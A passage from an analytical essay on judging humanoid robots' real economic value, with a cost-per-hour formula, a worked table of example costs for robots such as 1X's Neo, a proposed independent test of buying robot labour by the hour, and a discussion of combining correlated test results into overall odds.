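A purchase price says little about cost if the robot is slow, breaks often or needs someone watching it. Salvador argues that maintenance, supervision and the time spent correcting failures all belong in the calculation. A simple version of the cost of one hour's worth of human work is

C = [(P/L + M)/H + f × w]/s

where P is the robot's price, L its life in years, M its yearly maintenance cost, H the hours it works each year, f the share of that time for which a person is in control, w that person's hourly wage, and s the robot's speed relative to a human worker.

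Suppose a robot works 1,500 hours a year, maintenance costs 10% of its price each year, and remote operators earn $20 an hour. 1X charges $20,000 for Neo, and Rivière and Denain give a figure of $130,000 for Figure's humanoid. The other numbers are assumptions.

| Price | Life | Share of time under human control | Speed | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3 years | 50% | One third of human | $47 |
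| $20,000 | 3 years | 2% | One third of human | $19 |
| $20,000 | 6 months | 2% | One third of human | $85 |
| $20,000 | 3 years | 2% | Human | $6 |
| $130,000 | 3 years | 2% | One third of human | $114 |

Repairability matters as much as Lee suggests. If two robots have the same price and policy, one that wears out in six months costs more than four times as much per hour of useful work as one that lasts three years. Speed makes a threefold difference to that cost.

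Employers are in the best position to run this test, since they know what they paid workers for the same job, but they may not want to publish the results. An independent group could instead buy robot work by the hour at several sites and record every minute its own staff spent helping the robots.

The price of that work could still be misleading, because manufacturers may sell it below cost to win customers or collect training data, and may hire remote operators in countries with much lower wages. An evaluator should therefore report operators' hours separately from their pay. The test requires three different jobs because a purpose-built robot doing a single repetitive job could pass today, whichever forecast is right.

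### Combining the results

The first three tests are not independent, because one unusually good general model, or one company with an enormous budget, could pass all three. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 9, it would therefore be a mistake to multiply the ratios and turn even odds into 729 to 1.

Success in the first test makes success in the next more likely on both forecasts. Suppose each of the other two tests then has a 0.95 probability of success on one forecast and 0.6 on the other. Each success multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, and the final odds are about 23 to 1.

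The tests may also give a split result. If robots passed the first three but failed the last two, capability would have kept its recent pace while deployment stayed closer to the old one. Waymo's history suggests that such a gap could last for years. The opposite result, in which companies kept reordering robots that still needed frequent help in unfamiliar homes, would be more surprising. It would suggest that a lot of paid work depends less on transferring skills to new settings than household chores do, and that deployment could spread before the harder problems were solved.
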